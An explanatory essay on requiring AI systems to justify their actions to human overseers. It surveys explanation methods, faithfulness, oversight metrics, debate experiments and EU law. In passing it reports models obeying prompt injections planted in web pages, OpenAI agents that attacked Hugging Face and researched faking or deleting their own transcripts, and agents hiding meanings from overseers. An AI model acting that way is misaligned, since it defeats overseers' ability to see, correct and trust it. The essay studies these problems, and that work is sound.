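# Requiring AI systems to explain themselves to human overseers: reasons, evidence and limits

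## What it means to ask an AI system to explain itself to an overseer

Many AI systems now act, or propose to act, under a human overseer who can intervene. For example, software flags a bleed on a head scan, and a senior radiologist can overrule it. A coding program proposes to delete a folder and waits for a programmer to agree. An explanation requirement is a legal or technical rule that the system must give the overseer reasons for what it did or is about to do.

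Suppose a small building firm uses an AI agent to pay its bills. An agent is a program built around a language model (software that has learned to write from large amounts of text). It works through a task in steps and can use tools such as email or a bank's payment system. An invoice for $4,800 arrives from a roofing supplier that the firm has used for years. The order number matches, but the bank account number is new. The supplier may have changed banks, or the invoice may be a fraudster's imitation. The agent proposes to pay, and the firm's bookkeeper can accept the payment, ask about it, correct it or refuse it. The bookkeeper sees dozens of such proposals a day and has no time to redo the agent's work on each, so these decisions depend heavily on the reasons the agent gives.

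### The overseer

The bookkeeper is the overseer: a person who watches an AI system's work and has the power to correct, override or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening, and judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. Watching alone does not qualify. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for an effective overseer:

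- causal power, meaning that the person's intervention really changes something
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the risk and about what would reduce it
- self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention
- intentions that fit the role

An explanation can help with epistemic access but does little for the other three. For example, if the bookkeeper hears of payments only after the money has gone, a good explanation will not recover it.

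Other people want explanations for other purposes. If the firm refuses to pay, the roofing supplier wants to know why, and how to contest the refusal or avoid another. An engineer at the company that sells the agent wants to know why it mishandles a certain type of invoice, and can spend a week on the logs. The bookkeeper has one payment on the screen and perhaps a minute to review it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system into six roles: creators, operators, executors (who make decisions informed by the system), decision-subjects, data-subjects and examiners. The overseer is not listed as a separate role, and falls somewhere between executor and examiner.

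One person can hold several of these roles. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also overrides its mistakes. They use "oversight" more broadly than the bookkeeper's case suggests, to include developers who watch for a decline in performance over months and compliance officers who enforce regulations. Most of the evidence on explanations and stopping concerns oversight in the narrower sense, by a person who can stop a particular action or run.

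### Kinds of explanation

One long-established kind of explanation ranks the inputs. For the invoice, it might list the matching order number and the familiar supplier name as counting towards payment, and the new account number as counting slightly against. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a widely used method for producing such lists. It makes many copies of the case with pieces missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies close to the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In one demonstration, a classifier sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on data kept back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The weights apply only to cases close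 to the one being explained, and they suit single predictions better than long tasks. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, applied methods of this type to AI agents. They could identify which general behaviours were associated with success, but could not reliably identify which rule a particular failed run had broken.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. For example, the agent would have held the invoice for review if it had been for more than $5,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form for people affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000, instead of £30,000, would have secured the loan. Such an explanation doesn't require disclosing the system's inner workings. An overseer can also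 use counterfactuals, mostly to learn where the system's limits lie. But many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so somebody has to choose which to show. The bookkeeper would learn nothing about the new account number from the one about the $5,000 limit.

The bookkeeper could also ask the agent why it wants to pay, and the agent might answer, "The invoice matches an open order and the supplier is on the approved list." This is a post-hoc explanation, one that comes after the decision, as LIME's weights and most counterfactuals also do. In *Explaining in Time*, a paper about robots, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) separate three demands that people make of an explanation: what caused the action, what purpose it served, and which norms justify it. The agent's answer is a decent justification under the firm's payment policy, but it may not state what caused the decision. Arnold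 and colleagues object to explanations that offer a reconstruction after the fact in place of the system's actual decision process.

A chain of thought is text that a language model writes while it is still working. For the invoice, it might read: "Order matches, account differs from last time, supplier may have changed banks, amount is under the limit, pay." This is more useful to the bookkeeper than the stated reason because it mentions the changed account. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why such text can be part of the model's reasoning as well as a commentary on it. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. On hard tasks, some of the real reasoning must therefore appear in the text,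 though Korbak and colleagues add that other relevant reasoning may not. The argument may not apply to the invoice, since paying a bill is not a hard task.

Overseers also often do not see the chain of thought itself. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that the reasoning text they receive from its Claude models is a summary and never the raw version. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers of chat products to show users a summary instead of the raw text, which may contain harmful content or information not meant for them.

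An agent gives a plan before it acts. It might propose to match the invoice to the order, confirm the new account with the supplier by phone, and then pay. The bookkeeper can object before any money moves, but the plan cannot establish that the agent kept to it. Some products already ask for this kind of approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how Claude Code, a programming agent, asks its users to approve whole plans as well as single commands.

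The bookkeeper needs an action trace for that, which is a step-by-step record of what the agent did. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) use logs of the agent's actions, its tool calls, what the tools returned, and details such as timestamps. Their method splits the task into requirements and marks, for each one, whether the agent acted as if it were met and whether the log contains evidence that it was. It also separates the agent's own notes from information that came from outside. Suppose the log shows the agent opening the invoice, searching the orders and submitting the payment, with no call to the supplier. The agent then acted as if it had confirmed the account, but the log contains no evidence that it had. The method counts a requirement as supported even when the only evidence is the agent's own notes, which would worry a bookkeeper.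 Vineis and colleagues also observe that earlier trace tools mostly served developers looking for faults, who can tolerate a very long log.

Finally, researchers can try to read the model's internals, the long lists of numbers (activations) that it computes between input and output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn these into plain text. One copy of the model converts an activation into a description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. For the invoice agent, a description might mention possible fraud when the new account number came up, even if the agent wrote nothing of the kind. Anthropic reports that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so its researchers look for recurring themes and seek confirmation from other methods. The descriptions are also expensive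 to produce, and for now the method is a research tool that a bookkeeper would not have.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the supplier's email said "urgent, please pay today", and those words led the agent to propose payment. The agent's stated reason, that the invoice matches an open order, is true and convinces the bookkeeper, but it is not why the agent proposed to pay.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard terms for describing such explanations. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that produced the system's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. They point out that it is easy to get plausibility alone by training a separate component on human-written explanations and having it generate similar text for each decision. Nothing in that training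 ties the text to how the system decided.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a case in which a Claude model's explanation did not match how it reached its answer. To add 36 and 59, the model used parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. The mismatch did no harm here because the answer was right, but a similar mismatch about the invoice could cost $4,800.

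A full printout of a model's calculations would be perfectly faithful, but no overseer could use it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that complete faithfulness usually requires a complete description of the model, so any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

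Jacovi and Goldberg think an overseer cannot tell by careful reading whether an explanation describes the model's real reasoning, because a person who understood the model well enough to check this would not need the explanation. They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of how the model reached it. If the judge wrongly takes the account for the model's real reasoning, that may be worse than having no account.

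An unfaithful explanation can still help someone catch errors. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlighting has no connection to how the system decides, but users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better as a result. Whether explanations help people catch errors and whether they are faithful therefore need separate tests, since evidence of one does not establish the other. Testing for faithfulness is difficult because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open problem.

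### Stop rate, catch rate and false-stop rate

Whether explanations help an overseer is partly a question of counting. The easiest thing to count is the stop rate, the share of all actions that the overseer halts or refuses. It mixes two quantities. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the overseer stops, and the false-stop rate is the share of acceptable actions that the overseer stops. With p for the share of actions that are harmful, h for the catch rate and f for the false-stop rate, the stop rate s is

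s = p·h + (1 − p)·f

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 100 are harmful, so p is 0.1. The overseer reviews them without explanations, then with explanation A, then with explanation B.

| | Harmful payments stopped (of 100) | Acceptable payments stopped (of 900) | Total stops | Stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 90 | 140 | 14.0% |
| Explanation A | 80 | 45 | 125 | 12.5% |
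| Explanation B | 20 | 45 | 65 | 6.5% |

A change in the stop rate alone does not show whether oversight improved. Both explanations lower the stop rate and halve the false stops, but the number of harmful payments that get through falls from 50 to 20 with A and rises to 80 with B. A manager who saw only the last column might well prefer B, since work flows more smoothly and the overseer seems to trust the agent.

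Psychologists have a standard tool for separating these effects, signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people overseeing AI. It distinguishes how well someone tells bad cases from good ones and how readily they raise the alarm. The first quantity, sensitivity, is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. In the invented example d′ is 1.28 without explanations, 2.49 with A and 0.80 with B. Explanation B has made the overseer worse at telling the payments apart, as well as more reluctant to stop any of them.

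Counting only catches would be no better than counting stops, because an overseer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that scoring only the errors found rewards suspicion, and recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors. It is harder to judge an explanation that raises both h and f. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a needless stop.

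*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the stop rate moved the other way. The overseers were five language models, so the result does not carry over directly to people. Each model accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error, and the researchers varied the account of checking that came with each recommendation. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average whether the account was long, short or missing. In the most susceptible model, though, rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed. This raised its stop rate from just under 80% to about 98%, with almost no additional errors caught. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible, so the catch rate had little room to rise. Two of the five models, both from Anthropic, barely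 changed.

The stop rate can also change when the overseer doesn't. If having to give reasons makes the agent more careful, and harmful payments fall from 100 in 1,000 to 20, an overseer with the same catch rate (h) and false-stop rate (f) as before will make 108 stops instead of 140. A firm can get the number of stops from its records, but to find h and f, someone has to establish afterwards which payments were harmful, including those that nobody stopped.

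## Why people want AI systems to justify themselves to the humans in charge

People favour an explanation requirement for different reasons, and a rule that serves one may not serve another. Some want the bookkeeper to catch a fraudulent invoice before the firm pays it. Others are concerned about the supplier whose honest invoice the firm refuses to pay, or about the kind of AI that companies will build next. Each argument also depends on a premise that its supporters often don't state.

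### Catching errors before they do harm

A system's reasons can reveal a mistake while there is still time to stop it. Korbak and colleagues make this argument for chains of thought. Models that exploit a loophole in their task, or obey instructions that someone has planted in a web page, often write in their reasoning that they are doing so. One of the paper's examples is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An automated monitor could flag such text and then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person.

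A model's chain of thought is also useful after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models, acting autonomously, attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn in an interview for *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that many people have argued OpenAI could have stepped in much sooner if it had monitored the chains of thought better.

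All this assumes that the mistake shows in the explanation and that somebody reads it in time. Korbak and colleagues warn against taking a clean chain of thought as strong evidence of safety, because some of a model's reasoning may never appear in the text. The record may not be secure either. According to a Microsoft report described in *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. Microsoft concludes that overseers need independent evidence of what agents do.

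### Judging actions that people could not evaluate unaided

With a free hour, the bookkeeper could check the invoice without the agent's help. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is interested in decisions that the overseer could not check at all. He has given the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse all such proposals on principle, which would mean permanently giving up a large range of things that AI could do for people. An explanation that a layperson could assess would give the overseer an alternative to both.

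In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, Christiano examines whether such explanations are possible. He starts from two definitions of a good action. Under the first, an action is good to the extent that a person would judge it good after a long and idealised process of reflection. Christiano finds this concept useful, but nobody can carry out the reflection. Under the second, an action is good to the extent that the person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. A developer could use this definition by training AI systems to write the explanations and asking people to judge the actions. The risk is that after a good presentation, people approve actions they would reject if they had thought for long enough.

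Christiano assumes that the AI will choose whatever explanation is most compelling, and does not count on it to be honest or want to help. This is sensible because reviewers who can't judge the physics can reward only what convinces them, so training favours convincing explanations. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues make the same point about human experts, arguing that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and incorrect answers. The overseer therefore has to tell good actions from bad ones when the AI argues for both as persuasively as it can.

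The explanation has to cover alternatives and contrary evidence because a skilled advocate can find something to say for almost any action, so a list of advantages will sound much the same whether the action is good or bad. The case for paying the roofing supplier seems reasonable, since the order matches, the firm knows the supplier, and suppliers dislike being paid late. It looks much weaker when compared with spending two minutes on the phone to confirm the new account. Christiano remarks that such explanations may look more like arguments, even without an opponent. A single author need not write the whole explanation, since developers could train different parts towards different goals, such as making the case and finding fault with it. The explanation must also explain any unfamiliar concepts it uses.

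Christiano thought existing AI systems were poorly suited to testing the idea, because the test needs a system that knows more than its users and can also talk to them about it. He thought human experts were a better model. His proposed experiment takes a few experts in some field, a judge who knows almost nothing about it, and a hard question. The experts don't care about the judge or the truth. The judge has little time and wants to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared, but can only set their incentives. For example, the judge could ask one expert for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whoever is more persuasive. Christiano suggested trying this over two to eight hours, with play money if necessary, and comparing the judge's answers with the experts' own or with the known truth. The same experts should face several judges so they can learn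 which tricks work.

Christiano lists several gaps that would remain even after success. An AI system may know a great deal and be bad at explaining it. Human experts may keep to the norms of polite discussion even when they have an incentive to break them, or may be poor liars. And an AI's way of thinking could be much stranger to the judge than any physicist's. This strangeness worries Christiano more than the gap in ability, because he expects human contributions to AI control to have stopped mattering by the time AI systems are that far ahead of their users.

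In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran experiments similar to this one. They had pairs of people debate tricky physics problems, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, in front of judges who did not know the physics. When the debates were free-form, the judges were unreliable, even when they were clever, motivated and willing to spend about an hour. The person arguing for the wrong answer could dodge a question, pretend not to understand it, or change the subject.

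Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested an explanation from a single source more directly. Judges had to choose between two answers about a science-fiction story they had not read. An expert who had read it argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and could show them short quotations. Judges were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding an opposing expert, as in proposals for debate between AI systems, raised this to 84%. With a single expert, 52% of the judges' mistakes happened because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. Judges also did worse with skilled human experts than with GPT-4, which argued less well.

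The set-up was deliberately harsh, since a useful AI system would presumably argue for the wrong answer much less than half the time. But the effect of skill counts against the argument, which relies on good actions having an advantage over bad ones when each has the most persuasive explanation anyone can write. These results suggest that, with one explainer and no opponent, this advantage shrinks as the explainer improves.

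### Responsibility and standing to object

If the $4,800 does go to a fraudster, the firm's owner will want to know whether the bookkeeper ignored a warning or never received one. If the agent had to give its reasons at the time, the record would show which happened.

The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a political version of this argument. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a summary of his paper by the research group MINT, he holds that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, and that the growing use of opaque computer systems may make this impossible. Moving from explanation to responsibility also assumes that a system's reasons lead back to a person. The agent's reasons may show what the bookkeeper knew, but they will not identify who at the software company decided that a changed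 account number didn't require a phone call.

Other philosophers think that institutions owe people reasons, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) bases this on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers and adapt one's conduct to their rules. Her argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people have not chosen to deal with. She argues that people need to know both the rules that are supposed to justify a decision and what caused it, and that institutions can provide this without too great a burden. Stanford University introduced a 2020 interview with her by saying that people who get little or no reason for a decision have no basis for objecting to it. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, defend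 a similar right on the basis of trust.

These arguments concern people affected by a decision, and the bookkeeper is not one of them. The bookkeeper has power over the agent and can refuse a payment it proposes without owing it anything. Standing matters for the overseer only indirectly, because the firm cannot tell the roofing supplier why it won't pay if its own staff never had the reasons.

Some philosophers deny that even the people affected by a decision have a right to an explanation. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that no such right exists in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. They reject, among others, a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained and a right based on public reason, which is roughly the idea that a state must justify its power in terms its citizens could accept. According to MINT's summary of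 the paper, they accept that explanations can serve important purposes but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly aimed. Someone who wants the bookkeeper to have reasons in order to stop fraud can accept all of this, because that argument doesn't depend on a right to an explanation.

### Discouraging systems that people cannot follow

Peter McCluskey wants an explanation requirement mainly for its effect on what companies build. In *Require AGI to be Explainable* (Bayesian Investor, 2023), he looks for an alternative to pausing AI development. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.) He attributes much of the popular demand for explanations of loan decisions to rejected applicants looking for a scapegoat, and thinks that demand alone would not justify crippling AI progress. He finds the requirement more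 attractive because of the danger that AI systems will escape human control. He first thought it couldn't work, but then decided he had been too much of a perfectionist, since a regulation can be worth having even when compliance is patchy.

McCluskey proposes that investigators change something and see whether the AI's answer changes, rather than ask the AI for its reasons. The result is called a counterfactual explanation. Separate, well-vetted AI systems would do much of the work. His first example is a photograph of a leather oak, a plant that an AI might reasonably call either a bush or a tree. Changing one pixel at a time would produce a useless list, too long to read, so he asked ChatGPT which features to vary. It suggested height, trunk diameter, branch structure and leaf structure, which he thought was better than his own attempt. The method still needs an automated way to find out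 what the AI believes about the plant's height, which McCluskey thinks is mostly feasible.

The AI might also classify the oak differently depending on its recent history, such as whether it had just been asked about Christmas trees or poison oak. McCluskey expects that if developers had to document such effects, they would try harder to keep them small, which would make the system's behaviour easier to analyse.

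McCluskey's harder example is the question "do you plan to take over the world?" Small changes to the wording would reveal little, because the answer probably depends on something else, such as whether the AI expects to succeed. The AI could also say no because admitting to such a plan would be unwise. ChatGPT's suggestions were less helpful here because they included factors that nobody could realistically vary in an experiment, such as the AI's programming and its lack of ambition. McCluskey would rather locate the AI's belief about its chances of success, alter that belief by changing the model's internal activations, and ask again. He recognizes that an AI newly convinced it would succeed might try to take over. He would prefer that to happen while its makers are watching than at some unexpected moment, but he calls the approach far from ideally safe. He does not know whether the method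 is feasible, and he sees some risk that developers would falsely claim to have found the belief.

McCluskey expects a requirement to cost developers much more when their system relies on inhuman concepts than when people can hope to understand it. That would discourage the systems he considers hard to align, meaning hard to give the goals their makers intend. His argument assumes that systems people can understand are also safer. He admits that a law might be broad enough to block valuable software or have loopholes that defeat its purpose, and he predicts constant disputes over what counts as an adequate explanation. The law might come close to banning AI progress, or it might slow risky approaches more than safe ones. No strong version was politically feasible in 2023, and he thought it would take an alarming event to change that. By the end of the post, his initial enthusiasm had cooled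 to "a lukewarm endorsement".

Events in 2026 have made the incentive argument much less hypothetical. Writing out reasoning in English is slow, so competition may push companies towards models that reason in a form people can't read, which researchers call neuralese. In September, reports emerged that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in part of its Astra model. The technique lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything down, and makes the model cheaper to run. Several safety experts told Kahn that Astra itself worried them less than the precedent, which other companies might follow and take further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim takes this to mean that the model still has to write down much of its reasoning. Some critics consider this irrelevant because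 they want a norm that no company ever gives up readable reasoning for performance.

*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki is also one of the people who asked for such changes to be made public. He co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which suggests that developers consider whether to go ahead with a design whose reasoning people cannot monitor, and document the decision if they release the model. If the reasoning becomes less readable during training, they might go back to an earlier version. The paper sets no absolute rule, and a developer could reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in exchange for a much better-behaved model.

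Any such policy needs a way to measure readability. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to score chains of thought on whether a person can follow them and whether they contain all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well. The measure applies to a model's ordinary behaviour, and Emmons and colleagues say models trying to evade oversight need separate tests.

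The outlook has since worsened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything and how far they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at unwritten reasoning, as are models with certain design changes. Training by reward or on text written by other models can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. This is a problem for McCluskey's argument, because if ordinary progress makes reasoning harder to read, a strict requirement would affect nearly every leading developer and be closer to the near-ban he feared than to a tax on a few risky designs.

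Requiring explanations could also make them less informative. Korbak and colleagues worry that if companies show chains of thought to users, they will face legal or reputational pressure to train models to write text that looks safe. Overseers would then learn less from the text about what the model is doing. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing chains of thought to users. The same problem could affect any explanation that a regulator grades by reading it.

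Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models states the premise behind requiring explanations: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it." The company had not yet begun to train models on the draft when it opened a public consultation in September (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). However, Baronchelli argues that groups of agents can develop private meanings for ordinary English words, so an overseer could read every message and still misunderstand.

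### The case against requiring reasons

Joanna Bryson, who writes on the governance of AI, would put the burden of explanation on companies. Her *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)* compares regulating AI to auditing a bank. Auditors examine the bank's accounts, not the synapses in its employees' brains, and she considers it similarly useless to ask what every weight in a neural network does. She would require all commercial AI to come with an account of the human actions that led to its release, because the law can hold only humans responsible. She thinks most systems should also let investigators vary the inputs or inspect logs of inputs and outputs. Beyond that, companies could decide how much of the inner workings to explain, as long as they are held responsible for what their products do.

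Liability settles the question of responsibility better than anything the invoice agent could say about itself. It is also compatible with much of what an overseer needs, since an action trace is roughly an agent's accounts. But liability mostly takes effect after the harm. It gives the software company a reason to build a careful agent but doesn't help the bookkeeper with the payment on the screen. For harms that no company could pay for, such as those McCluskey has in mind, the threat of a lawsuit may not be much of a deterrent.

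Others say that overseers should ask for proof of reliability and worry less about reasons. The philosopher Alex London has argued this for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. Insisting on reasons may even make decisions worse. A hiring panel that scored only formal qualifications could easily explain its choices, but it would miss good candidates whose promise nobody could have defined in advance. Bryson, however, doubts that AI developers face a trade-off between transparency and performance.

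Reliability is the better test where people can score the outcomes and new cases resemble old ones. Neither condition holds for the overseers in Christiano's example, who may have no independent way to tell whether the AI's advice was good. The bookkeeper has a smaller version of this problem. Even if an agent has paid 10,000 bills correctly, a fraudster can design an invoice that fools it. The agent's record is a good reason to let it handle routine bills, but the bookkeeper can't tell from that record which of today's forty proposals to refuse.

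John Zerilli and co-authors have charged people with a double standard for demanding from machines a kind of explanation that they do not get from one another. Bryson agrees at least that people often don't know why they do things. They guess, using ideas about themselves that they have largely picked up from others. For this reason, a reader who commented on her post had given up on requiring AI operators to explain the reasoning behind decisions, and suggested requiring a justification instead. Humans can provide a justification, and others can challenge it.

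One reason to treat machines differently from people is that we have long experience of how people go wrong, and much less of how language models do. Another is that a bookkeeper's bad habit affects one firm, while thousands of firms may run the same agent with the same fault. The commenter's compromise would be enough for the supplier who wants to contest a refusal, since a justification can be sound or unsound whatever caused the decision, but it would not be enough for catching fraud, because the agent can give a fair justification for a payment that something else led it to propose.

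## What laws and company rules require

Lawmakers have mostly put the duty to explain on companies, as Bryson recommends. The required explanations go mainly to people affected by a decision, such as rejected loan applicants, and often arrive weeks later. Developers' own rules come closer to what the bookkeeper needs, because under them the system itself is supposed to show what it is doing while somebody can still stop it. But outsiders have little power to enforce these rules.

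### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its main duties on explanation and oversight for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone software for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The second group is AI in products already subject to safety law, such as medical devices. Paying invoices falls into neither group, so these duties would not help the bookkeeper even if the building firm were in Europe. Hiring falls into the first group. Suppose the firm also buys software that scores applicants for a roofing job, and an office manager reviews the scores.

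Article 13 applies to the software's maker, which the Act calls the provider. The provider must design the system so that its customer, the deployer, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. This is largely a duty to write a good manual. If the software gives an applicant 62 out of 100, the office manager should be able to find out what a 62 means and how accurate the scores are, but the software need not explain why this applicant got a 62. The manual must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system offers no explanations seems to have nothing to describe.

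Article 14 concerns the overseer. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist
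- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

An inspector can check the stop button by pressing it, but the other items are harder to check. The one on automation bias only requires the provider to help the office manager stay aware of the bias, which a warning on the screen might achieve. The provider doesn't have to show that the manager resists it. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. In most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

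Deployers have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The breach would be a badly designed system, a poor manual or an untrained overseer. The Act has no specific penalty for a single misleading explanation on the office manager's screen.

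The rejected applicant has a separate right, under Article 86, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The building firm gives the explanation after the decision, if the applicant asks for it. The firm might truthfully reply that the software gave a low score and the manager agreed with it. That describes the AI system's role, but a court might well want more detail on the decision's main elements. The Act does not list breaches of Article 86 among those with fixed maximum fines, so the penalty for a poor explanation depends largely on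 national law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies within its remit to explain their AI systems. The Office can fine a company that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. During an inspection, it can also impose daily penalties until the company answers correctly and completely.

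### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in products. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

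The Commission can also limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, for products already covered by a sector safety law that gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify how. A radiologist who oversees a scan-reading tool could therefore rely partly on medical device law.

Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, belongs to a different chapter, and the amendment did not change it. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, notes that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates. On that basis, the right took effect on 2 August 2026. However, lawmakers postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Another amended clause, in Article 111, exempts companies from the Act's high-risk rules for any system already on the market when those rules begin, unless its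 design later changes significantly. This exemption covers every hiring tool on sale in December 2026. Read literally, the clause means that hardly any company yet has to give a rejected applicant an explanation.

The exemption could last for years, because a company can keep selling copies of an exempt model after 2027 as long as the design stays the same. Software that its maker overhauls every few months will probably lose the exemption sooner. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

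One duty that would affect the bookkeeper of a European firm today concerns training. Since February 2025, companies that use AI have had to attend to their staff's AI literacy. Under the July amendment, which softened this duty, companies must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

### Data protection law

Europeans who want an explanation in 2026 have a better chance under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful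 information about the logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025 how much that phrase requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet said the method was a trade secret.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is the counterfactual form that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected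 material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case.

"Actually applied" in effect requires a faithful explanation, though the Court did not use that term. The ruling also means that, in a dispute over trade secrets, somebody outside the company sees the underlying material, but it sets no method for comparing the explanation with that material. Companies that violate these rights risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

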